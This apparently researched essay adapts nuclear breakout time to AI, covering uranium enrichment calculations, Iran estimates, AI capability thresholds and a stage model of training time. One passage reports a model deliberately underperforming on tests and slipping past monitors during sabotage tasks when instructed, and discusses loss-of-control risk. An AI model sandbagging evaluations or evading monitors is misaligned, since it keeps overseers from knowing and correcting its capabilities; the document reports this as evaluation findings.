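# Breakout time for AI: how fast a state could reach dangerous capability

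## What is nuclear breakout time, and why apply it to AI?

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need, once it decided to build a nuclear bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one. Governments and analysts have used the measure mostly for Iran, and the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers aimed for a breakout time of one year. Since 2025, a few writers on AI governance have borrowed the term to ask how long a state would need to build a dangerous AI system if it left, broke or ignored an international agreement to stop developing such systems.

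Nuclear breakout time has a formula, and people have debated the concept publicly for more than fifteen years. There is little comparable work on AI breakout time so far, so it helps to look first at how the calculation works for uranium and where it has gone wrong.

### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and enrichment means raising that share. The usual tool is the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them and pass the gas from one to the next. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to below 5%, some research reactors use 20%, and weapons need about 90%.

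The standard measure of "one bomb" comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. It counts 25 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to at least 20%, as one "significant quantity". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that this is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a device "cannot be excluded", with an allowance for losses in manufacture, and not the minimum a bomb requires, as many people assume. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. The choice of quantity affects how often inspectors must visit, because they time their visits so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between them. Moore points out that if the IAEA halved its plutonium figure, it would have to inspect about twice as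 often, and it is already short of money. Breakout time depends on the same convention, so halving the quantity would also halve the breakout time.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). They begin with a value function, which gives each kilogram of uranium a number according to how well sorted it is:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the material approaches pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. The separative work of a production run is the total value of everything that comes out, minus the total value of what went in:

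Work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

F, P and W are the masses of the feed, product and waste (which engineers call tails), and f, p and w are their concentrations. If the plant loses no uranium, F = P(p − w)/(f − w) and W = F − P.

The 2015 deal left Iran a plant with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. Each delivers about 0.9 SWU a year, so the whole plant could do about 4,550. The target is 25 kg of uranium-235, which at 90% enrichment means 27.8 kg of uranium. If the operators start from natural uranium at 0.711% and discard waste at 0.3%, they need 6,062 kg of feed and produce 6,035 kg of waste. The value per kilogram is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Weighted by mass, the work required is 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU, which would take the plant roughly 14 months.

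A state that already holds part-enriched uranium starts further along.

| Starting material | Uranium fed in | Separative work | Time with 5,060 IR-1 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 6,062 kg | 5,360 SWU | about 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 838 kg | 1,457 SWU | about 117 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 43 kg | 90 SWU | about 7 days |

This assumes that the waste is only as enriched as natural uranium when the starting material is 3.67% enriched, and that it is 3.67% enriched when the starting material is at 60%. In both cases the operators can feed the waste back in at a lower stage of enrichment.

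Uranium enriched to 3.67%, a level suited only to reactor fuel, has already had 73% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. At 60%, it has had 98%. Most of the work comes early because enrichment means removing uranium-238, and nearly all of it is removed in the early stages. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and enrichment to 3.67% removes 113 of them. At 60%, only two remain for every three atoms of uranium-235, and at 90%, one remains for every nine. Going from 60% to 90% therefore removes only about half an atom of uranium-238 per atom of uranium-235. The table shows the same reduction in kilograms.

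The formula also shows how a limit on machines trades off against a limit on stockpiled uranium. The deal allowed Iran 5,060 machines and 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching that much uranium takes about 940 SWU, roughly a year's work for 1,050 IR-1 machines. Starting from that stock, Iran would have needed about 4,415 SWU more, or some 354 days. This rough estimate is close to the official one-year figure, but the match depends on the assumed output of each machine. At 1.0 SWU a year instead of 0.9, the answer is 318 days.

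### The estimates for Iran

Public claims about an Iranian breakout go back at least to February 2009, when the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, reported that Iran had reached "breakout capability", according to a chronology by the American broadcaster KTVZ. The institute meant that Iran held enough low-enriched uranium for one weapon. An IAEA official promptly urged caution, since Iran would still have had to turn that stock into highly enriched uranium. Later estimates tried to determine how long that enrichment would take.

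During the negotiations that led to the 2015 deal, the Obama administration put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The formula gives a similar answer. Iran was then running roughly 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and held several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. At about 9,000 SWU a year, those centrifuges would take about two months to supply the 1,457 SWU needed.

The agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time. According to the October edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, its limits on machines and stock meant that, for at least ten years, Iran would have needed at least a year to make enough material for one weapon at its declared plants. The limits were due to start expiring in January 2026, and breakout time would then have begun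 to fall even if everyone had kept to the terms.

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the 2015 nuclear deal, and from July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding one limit after another. By March 2022 a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated 12 days, even though Iran had slowed its production of highly enriched uranium and diluted some of its stock (Bernard, 2023, *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*). In May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week".

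Most of this collapse follows from the table. Iran had begun enriching to 60%, and from that level even the modest plant of 2015 would have finished in a week. By 2025 Iran had far more centrifuges, some of them much better. Even at the old IR-1 rate, 22,000 centrifuges would have done the 90 SWU of work in under two days, so a good part of the official estimate of a week was presumably time for rearranging the plant and handling the gas.

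State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran had gone back to the 2015 limits, its breakout time would have lengthened but stayed under a year. Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges since 2015, and that knowledge was harder to reverse than the size of its uranium stockpile. Iran could ship uranium abroad and put machines into storage, but its engineers would still know how to run the better models and would use them in a breakout.

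In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites over 12 days. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported the institute's assessment that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at three sites and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output there. Trump had said that the strikes obliterated the programme, but officials cited in MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) described an early Defense Intelligence Agency finding that they had set the programme back by "a few months".

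These two assessments are compatible because the institute was counting centrifuges, which were gone, while the uranium, as far as anyone knows, survived. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, gives the IAEA's estimate that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the first bombs fell, enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further. (At 43 kg a weapon, the table gives the same number.) If a damaged programme had only a small hidden plant with 500 IR-1 centrifuges, starting from natural uranium it would need almost 12 years to enrich enough for one bomb, but starting from 60% it would need about ten weeks.

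Since the strikes, officials speaking to the press have mostly given a different quantity, the time to a finished weapon. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026), citing people familiar with the intelligence, reports that US agencies estimated this time at three to six months before June 2025 and nine months to a year afterwards. The second war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, did not change the estimate, partly because American forces mainly attacked conventional military targets. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst who led assessments of the Iranian programme, says in Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* that another reason is that Iran probably keeps its nuclear material in tunnels too deep for American munitions to reach.

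By the autumn of 2026, nobody outside Iran had the data to recalculate its breakout time. US and Iranian officials both said that enrichment had not resumed, and the Congressional Research Service described the current assessed timeline to a weapon as unclear. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on material this close to weapons grade. But inspectors had been unable to check the uranium enriched to 60% since the bombing began, and Iran refused to discuss their return while it was under threat of attack, as Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reported on 13 November. Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency the day before the first strikes. Inspectors have never seen it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian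 enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### What the figure leaves out

To turn enriched uranium gas into a bomb, engineers have to convert it to metal, cast and machine the metal into a core, and surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly. When the 2015 deal was concluded, US intelligence thought that Iran would need about a year for these steps and could carry them out while it was still enriching. The time to a weapon therefore depended on whichever job was slower. Under the deal, enrichment and weapon-building would each have taken about a year, so a weapon was about a year away. By 2022 enrichment would have taken only a week, roughly a fiftieth as long, but the official estimate of the time to a weapon had hardly changed because weapon-building would still have taken about a year.

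That is a serious objection to breakout time as a measure of danger, though estimates of how long it takes to build a weapon are also uncertain. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran needed "several months" but did not explain his estimate. IAEA reports have indicated that Iran lacks a viable weapon design and a suitable detonation system. Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Ynetnews that these killings made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. He thinks bombing can destroy know-how, though not knowledge.

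Timing the uranium step is still useful because inspectors can monitor it. Enrichment needs a plant with thousands of machines and a supply of declared feed, which they can check on site. A handful of specialists can do much of the later work in ordinary-looking workshops, so outsiders may have nothing more to watch for once the material has left the plant.

Hidden plants are a worse problem. The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would break out at its declared sites while inspectors were watching, which is probably the least attractive way to do it. Analysts call using secret sites "sneakout", and the US government long thought it the more likely route. The April edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) said that the breakout concept "does not accurately measure Tehran's nuclear weapons capability". By October the report had softened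 this, calling the concept an incomplete measure of Iran's potential. Neither Washington nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment, and both said, before and after the deal, that they expected to catch an attempt at a known or hidden site. Those assurances mostly date from years when inspectors were in the country.

Breakout time also doesn't measure intent. It is counted from when a government decides to build a bomb, and how fast it could proceed is poor evidence of whether it will decide to. In 2025 Iran could have produced a bomb's worth of uranium in about a week. US intelligence said publicly that Iran was not building a weapon, and the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. Israel and the United States attacked anyway, arguing, as Murphy recounts, that Iran was getting too close to being able to make one.

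A short breakout time can be dangerous for the state that has it. *What good is a nuclear threshold capability* (2026), a study of Iran's conduct in the regional war of 2023 to 2025, finds that Iranian leaders probably saw being on the nuclear threshold as an advantage until about April 2024, and took visible steps to improve their ability to make weapons-grade uranium. The study concludes that the programme ultimately undermined Iran's security. The attackers justified the attack by pointing to much the same capability that was meant to deter it.

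Officials who defended the measure did not really dispute any of this, but said its purpose was narrower. A State Department official described it to the Congressional Research Service in 2021 as "a useful metric to help quantify" what the United States wanted from the talks, and as a way to structure the bargaining over technical limits. The official admitted that it had also helped sell the deal politically. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on Obama's National Security Council, said one year was chosen because other governments would need that time to organise a response to an Iranian move.

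This is a sound defence of using the number in negotiations. Breakout time gave negotiators a common unit, without which they could not have judged whether a concession on machines, stock or enrichment level made up for a demand on another. Wolfsthal also explains that a year mattered because it gave other states time to act. The problem was that politicians and journalists came to read this design target as a forecast of when Iran would have the bomb.

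This defence is weaker once the inspectors have gone. The calculation requires the number of centrifuges and the weight of the enriched uranium stock, and neither has been available for Iran since June 2025. The Arms Control Association wrote in its *Country Resources* in April 2026 that, without effective verification, the limits in any new agreement would do very little to prevent proliferation. The group, which favours negotiated limits, also thinks that the risk "cannot be bombed away".

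### From uranium to AI

The term entered the AI debate through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the risks of advanced AI since the 2000s and has turned mainly to policy in recent years. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out about 400 research questions and, in its glossary, defines breakout time as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities. Barnett and Scher believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably escape human control and could kill everyone. They want governments to build the means to stop the development of such AI worldwide, and then to use them.

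The question arises even for readers who doubt that forecast. Barnett and Scher raise it most directly for a world without any agreement, in which great powers keep AI in check by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They ask how long a state would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability, depending on where it started. A government considering sabotage needs the answer to know how long it can wait, while one considering a treaty needs it for Wolfsthal's reason, to know how much time it would have if another party cheated. A September 2026 essay on LessWrong, a web forum that has long discussed AI risk, used the Iran deal as a direct model and proposed setting the limits of an AI pause by breakout time.

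AI development resembles uranium enrichment in that both depend on physical equipment that outsiders may be able to count. Enrichment uses halls of centrifuges, while developers train the most advanced AI on many thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, hard to make and bulky once installed. Barnett and Scher note that rival states can probably see a good deal of each other's AI work for this reason, but that this could change.

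The analogy is weak in other respects. Physicists can say how much uranium-235 a bomb takes to within a factor of about two, and the IAEA has set a figure that everyone uses, but there is no agreed level at which AI capability counts as dangerous. The separative work needed to enrich uranium from 3.67% to 90% can be calculated, while no comparable formula links an amount of computing to a given ability. Engineers already use AI models to help build later ones, whereas having uranium at 60% does not speed up the enrichment of the next kilogram. The Iran deal also bound a state that had no bomb and few centrifuges by the standards of a large nuclear power, while an AI agreement would have to cover states that already have very capable models and very large numbers of chips.

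An AI model is essentially a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on vast amounts of text and other data, and later on practice tasks, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the results. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The largest training runs take more than 10^26 FLOP. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so compute matters a great deal to anyone who wants to limit AI.

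The chips that do this work differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, and it can perform about 10^15 operations a second. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. In the comparison with the enrichment plant, FLOP correspond roughly to separative work, and H100-equivalents to the number of centrifuges.

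Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called its weights. They fit in a file, and whoever has the file can run the model or train it further without repeating the original training. Like partly enriched uranium, the weights embody work already done, but a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, so customers see only its answers.

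Even a model's outputs are useful to a rival. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gains part of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Distillation is one form of algorithmic progress, the broader term for better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Uranium enrichment has no real counterpart to this. A better centrifuge does separative work faster, but getting from natural uranium to enough material for a bomb still takes 5,360 SWU.

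A halt is an agreed and enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI. Barnett and Scher envision a worldwide moratorium that lasts until researchers can show that continuing is safe, which they think could take decades. A halt alone would not remove existing chips or erase existing model weights. A state that broke out would start from whatever the agreement had let it keep, as Iran would have started from its 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg of uranium gas.

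## When does an AI breakout begin and end?

Breakout time is an interval, but nobody has yet settled when it starts or ends for AI. In their glossary, Barnett and Scher define it as ending with either dangerous capabilities or "certain AI activities". Elsewhere they describe it as the time an actor would need for particular prohibited activities, and later as the time it takes to succeed "once efforts start in earnest".

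These differences can change a state's breakout time. If certain AI activities are enough, a state that would need five years to make a chip like the H100 has a breakout time of five years, even though it would have no dangerous AI by then. If the end has to be a dangerous capability, the same state might get there much sooner with chips it already owns. Only the phrase about efforts starting in earnest defines a start, and it does so loosely.

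It is also unclear whose efforts count. A government runs its own uranium programme, but private companies do most of the leading AI work, and development spans tens of firms and countries (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). A company could reach a dangerous capability before its government had decided to race. Restricting the term to states keeps it close to its nuclear meaning. Breakout time is then the time from a state's decision to race until a specified dangerous AI capability exists.

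### When to start the clock

In a hypothetical case, a government that has joined a halt agreement decides in January to race. In March it moves chips to an undeclared building, which the agreement forbids. In June a foreign intelligence service notices how much power the building uses. In August the government gives four months' notice that it is leaving the agreement. It has a dangerous model the following January.

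| Clock starts at | Time until the dangerous model exists |
|---|---|
| The decision (January) | 12 months |
| The first forbidden act (March) | 10 months |
| The first act that others notice (June) | 7 months |
| Notice of withdrawal (August) | 5 months |
| Withdrawal takes effect (December) | 1 month |

Every row describes the same programme, so two analysts who agree on all the facts could still publish figures that differ by a factor of twelve.

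Nuclear analysts measure breakout time from a state's decision to break out. That is the best starting point for AI too, because the result then depends only on what the state has and can do. But outsiders rarely see the decision and may never learn its date. A state can also shorten its breakout time before it decides anything, as Iran did by building up its stock of 60% uranium. A state under an AI halt could do the same without breaking any rules, by building power stations, training engineers and buying whatever chips the agreement allowed.

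Formal withdrawal at least has a documented date, but governments can dispute even that. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If an outsider that had been far behind acquired enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and started building a data centre for them, members could leave in time to stay ahead. The short notice would also suit a member that had quietly prepared to race, since it would be free of the limits four months after announcing its exit.

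Finke points out that when an agreement has an expiry date, developers who are confident that governments will not renew it can spend its last months preparing for what comes after. A state could then break out without violating the agreement or withdrawing from it.

The date of the first forbidden act depends on what the agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored sites, and restrict some research into AI methods. A racing state would probably break one of these rules long before it had dangerous AI. This is a good reason to write strict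 rules, since other states would still have time to respond.

Breakout time is clearer when counted from the decision, with the time to detection treated as a separate figure. The first act that others notice matters most to the governments that would have to respond, but its date depends on their inspectors and satellites as much as on the racing state. In the invented case, a better intelligence service might have spotted the building in April, which would have added two months to a count that starts at detection, with no change in the programme.

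### When to stop it

Four end points come up repeatedly: AI that automates AI research, AI that gives real help with mass-casualty weapons, AI that could take control from humans, and a lead over rivals large enough to be decisive. AI companies already test for some of these, and when they release a model, they publish the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tracks three areas in its *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It rates models against two ascending levels, High and Critical. Its rival Anthropic has its own thresholds. Outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute run some of the tests, but the companies decide the ratings.

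AI that automates AI research is probably the most important end point for timing, because whatever comes after it would come faster. Such a system would have to choose experiments, write and run the code, and judge the results without waiting for people. OpenAI launched two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. It rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI has not rated Astra Critical, the level for models that can carry on AI research by themselves. Anthropic's threshold is based on an effect rather than a skill, namely a dramatic acceleration of progress attributable to AI. Speed is the right measure for breakout time, but a developer can measure an acceleration only once it has begun.

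Automation also has more than one milestone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, uses two: an "Automated Coder" that automates machine-learning engineering, and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's full-speed scenario, which borrows its main figures from the AI Futures Project, the second arrives 18 months after the first. At that pace, a state six months from the first milestone would be two years from the second, and journalists could report either figure as its breakout time.

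For weapons, the end point is a model that helps people make something they could not otherwise have made. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, gave the example of a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Companies now use more than one threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers help with making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, while CB-2 covers new ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capability but not CB-2. It also judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, largely because the model showed poor strategic judgement and offered few expert-level ideas when people worked with it. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for the Critical level.

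The newer biology tests are meant to measure scientific judgement as well as knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one called Bio-Probe, in which the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the chance that the results support the hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics, so they should not have been in the model's training data. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents prediction methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately. In a third test, by Sequitur Research, Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on its own work. All of these tests use harmless stand-ins, so someone still has to judge what a score implies about the model's ability to help with a weapon.

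Nobody can test directly for an AI that could take control from humans, since a successful test would be a catastrophe. Developers instead look for the abilities it would need, such as hacking. A model meets OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, and both GPT-6.2 models have also reached it.

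Another relevant capability is evading oversight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, when instructed to, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. It could also sometimes get past them when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found the model less likely than its predecessor to break rules without being told to, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, ran alignment tests for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the institute also examined how well people could monitor the model.

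Anthropic has come closest to giving an overall verdict on loss of control. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The evasion results also cast some doubt on the other ratings, because if a model underperformed on purpose without being told to, its developer could pass an end point without knowing it.

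A decisive lead is different because it depends on what rivals have, so testing a model cannot establish it. Barnett and Scher define a decisive strategic advantage as a position from which one actor could achieve world domination and nobody could effectively challenge it. They also list reasons an actor might not reach that position, including that even superintelligent AI might not stop a nuclear-armed rival from striking back. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the American research organisation RAND, simulates an economic version. In its simulations, the same small early lead can fade as technology spreads or pass a threshold and grow into extreme dominance, depending on conditions. Such dominance can emerge even if AI does not improve itself, for example when profits pay for infrastructure that rivals cannot match.

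One run of Gan's model shows that whether a breakout counts as decisive can depend on the definition. The weaker power cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause, and the stronger one does nothing until the pause ends. The weaker power takes the lead during the pause, but the stronger one still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. This breakout was not decisive if that means reaching the final milestone first, but it may have been if a state can use a temporary lead while it lasts. Gan assumes that a temporary lead is valuable and says the model does not establish this.

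Anyone who holds the weights of a model that has already passed a threshold has a breakout time of zero. By the companies' own ratings, models have now passed OpenAI's Critical level for hacking and the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, even without counting any stronger models that companies have not released. Customers who can only send requests to a model face its refusals and the company's monitoring, but a government that took over the servers would not. A halt that began today could keep states from reaching the remaining thresholds, but it would come too late for these two.

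### The missing 25 kg

AI has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's 25 kg of uranium-235, so breakout has no fixed end point, and a government could pick whichever one suits its policy. A hawk could choose the Automated Coder and say that a rival is six months away, while a dove could choose world domination and say decades. The companies' thresholds may not become a standard either. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

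The objection is partly overstated, because the 25 kg figure is also a convention. But competing nuclear figures differ only by a factor of about two, while competing end points for AI can be years apart.

The simplest solution is to give a separate time for each end point. A state's breakout time might be zero for Critical-level hacking, six months for an automated coder and two years for an AI that outperforms every scientist. Analysts eventually did something similar for Iran, giving one figure for the uranium and another for the finished weapon. This works well for the hawk and the dove, because both have to say which figure they are using. It helps negotiators less, because they would still need to agree on one end point before they could trade concessions based on it. Each figure is also reliable only if the test behind it is.

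Another option is to use training compute as a proxy, as Scher and colleagues do, so that engineers can calculate the end point. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations. Compute works well as a legal limit because inspectors can count chips, but it is a much weaker measure of danger. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they chose a cautious limit.

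The AI capability that a given amount of compute can produce also changes over time. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit, even one below what developers commonly use, because data and methods would keep getting better. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today, which is about twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The treaty's compute figure would therefore need regular revision, unlike the 25 kg figure.

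The remaining option is to give a range, which accelerating progress can narrow because the later stages take less time. In Gan's scenario, capability runs on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the AI that surpasses all scientists. A developer at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. Two experts who disagree about whether the danger begins at 0.5 or at 1 would therefore date it only three months apart, but an expert who thinks it begins at 0 would date it 15 to 18 months earlier than they do. The three-month gap depends on Gan's assumption that AI at the top of the scale makes research ten times as fast as AI at the bottom. With steadier progress, the gap would be wider.

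At present, probably the best anyone can do is estimate a range of times to a stated end point. That is enough to show that one set of limits leaves more time than another, but AI has no single agreed end point like the one used for the uranium figure.

### Measures that are easy to confuse with it

The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The time a leader could safely stop for is the catch-up time, which can be much longer than the raw lead, though people often treat the two as the same. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to reach a leader that has halted, because it has been learning from the leader and has less left to learn as it catches up. Scher and colleagues give a shorter estimate, that the nearest Chinese company might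 catch up around six months into an American pause.

Catch-up time ends when a follower reaches the leader's level of capability, while breakout time ends when it reaches a dangerous level. A follower would have to overtake a leader that had stopped below the dangerous level to reach it, but would reach it before catching up with a leader that had stopped above it.

Breakout time also differs from AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will arrive. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for AI automating its own research range from 2028 to 2033. These forecasts include a guess about what companies and governments will choose to do, whereas breakout time is counted from a decision to build dangerous AI. If a halt were going to hold for 30 years, a good forecaster would put dangerous AI decades away, even though every member state might be able to build it within a year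 of deciding to.

Time to detection overlaps with the breakout and runs from when a state begins to cheat until others find out. Gan adds the time needed to act on the discovery and requires the total to be shorter than the catch-up time, so that the leader can restart while it is still ahead. For example, if the catch-up time is 12 months and inspectors take eight months to find a secret programme, the leader's government would be a month too late if it needed another five months to restart its own research.

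## How would an AI breakout time be calculated?

An analyst can split the path to a dangerous model into stages, estimate how long each would take and combine the results, even though AI has no equivalent of the separative work formula used for uranium enrichment.

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher left most of these stage lengths as open questions, along with details such as whether making AI chips in older factories would reduce performance by a factor of 1.3 or 5. Later work has answered some of these questions. Finke gives construction times for data centres, and Gan has modelled the research stage. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked out how three AI companies divide their computing between experiments and training. Much less work has examined how long a government needs to organise itself.

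### The stages and how they combine

A state that decides to race must first mobilise, which means finding the money, assigning the people and taking over or setting up a developer. It also needs chips and a site with enough power and cooling to run them. Its researchers have to work out what to train, mostly by experimenting on smaller models. They then do the main training run, train the model further on practice tasks and test it.

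Some of this can happen at the same time. The state can order chips while builders work on the site, and its researchers can experiment on chips it already owns. The main run needs all three to be ready, so it starts when the slowest of them finishes:

Breakout time = mobilising + longest of (chips, site, research) + main run + further training and testing

Suppose the chips take 9 months, the site 12 and the research 14. If all three proceed at the same time, the breakout time is 14 months. An embargo that delayed the chips by four months would give other states no extra time, because the chips would still arrive before the research was finished. A six-month delay would give them one extra month.

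These stages take longer for a state with few chips of its own. Its researchers cannot do much until the new site is running, so the 14 months of research come after the 12 months of building, for a total of 26 months.

A dangerous capability can exist before anyone has tested for it, so testing counts toward breakout time only where the results guide further training. A state in a hurry might skip other tests.

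### The main training run

The main run is the easiest stage to calculate. As with enrichment, the analyst divides the work required by the rate at which the machines do it:

Training time = required FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

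Ten thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second and running at 40% utilisation, do 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take them 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years. If better methods reached the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the run would need 10^26 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, after a tenfold efficiency gain |
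|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 8 years | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 290 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 58 days | 6 days |

A tenfold gain in efficiency shortens this stage exactly as much as having ten times the chips. It saves the owner of 500,000 chips about seven weeks and the owner of 10,000 chips more than seven years. Scher and colleagues estimate that efficiency has historically risen threefold a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of whether countries can build their own frontier AI, estimates that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, which is nearly the same rate. At either rate, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years.

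Such a gain may not fully carry over from one run to another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates improvements that help at any scale from those that help mainly at high compute. A developer who measured a tenfold gain on a very large run might therefore get less than that on the smaller run the gain was supposed to make possible.

A state would not start the eight-year run immediately, because it could finish sooner by waiting for more efficient training methods. If the required compute falls threefold a year, a state with 10,000 chips that waits s years before starting will finish after s + 7.9/3^s years. This total is shortest when the state waits about two years and then trains for 11 months. Its realistic training time, including the wait, is therefore just under three years, provided it can invent or obtain the better methods. At that rate of progress, delaying the start can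 bring forward the finish of any run that would last longer than about 11 months.

Waiting for more chips can also be a mistake. A state with 100,000 chips could finish training in 290 days if it started at once. Waiting for a site with 500,000 chips would let it finish sooner only if the site were ready within about 230 days, so a state facing a year of construction should train on the chips it has. An analyst who assumes that a racing state must build a new site first may overestimate its breakout time.

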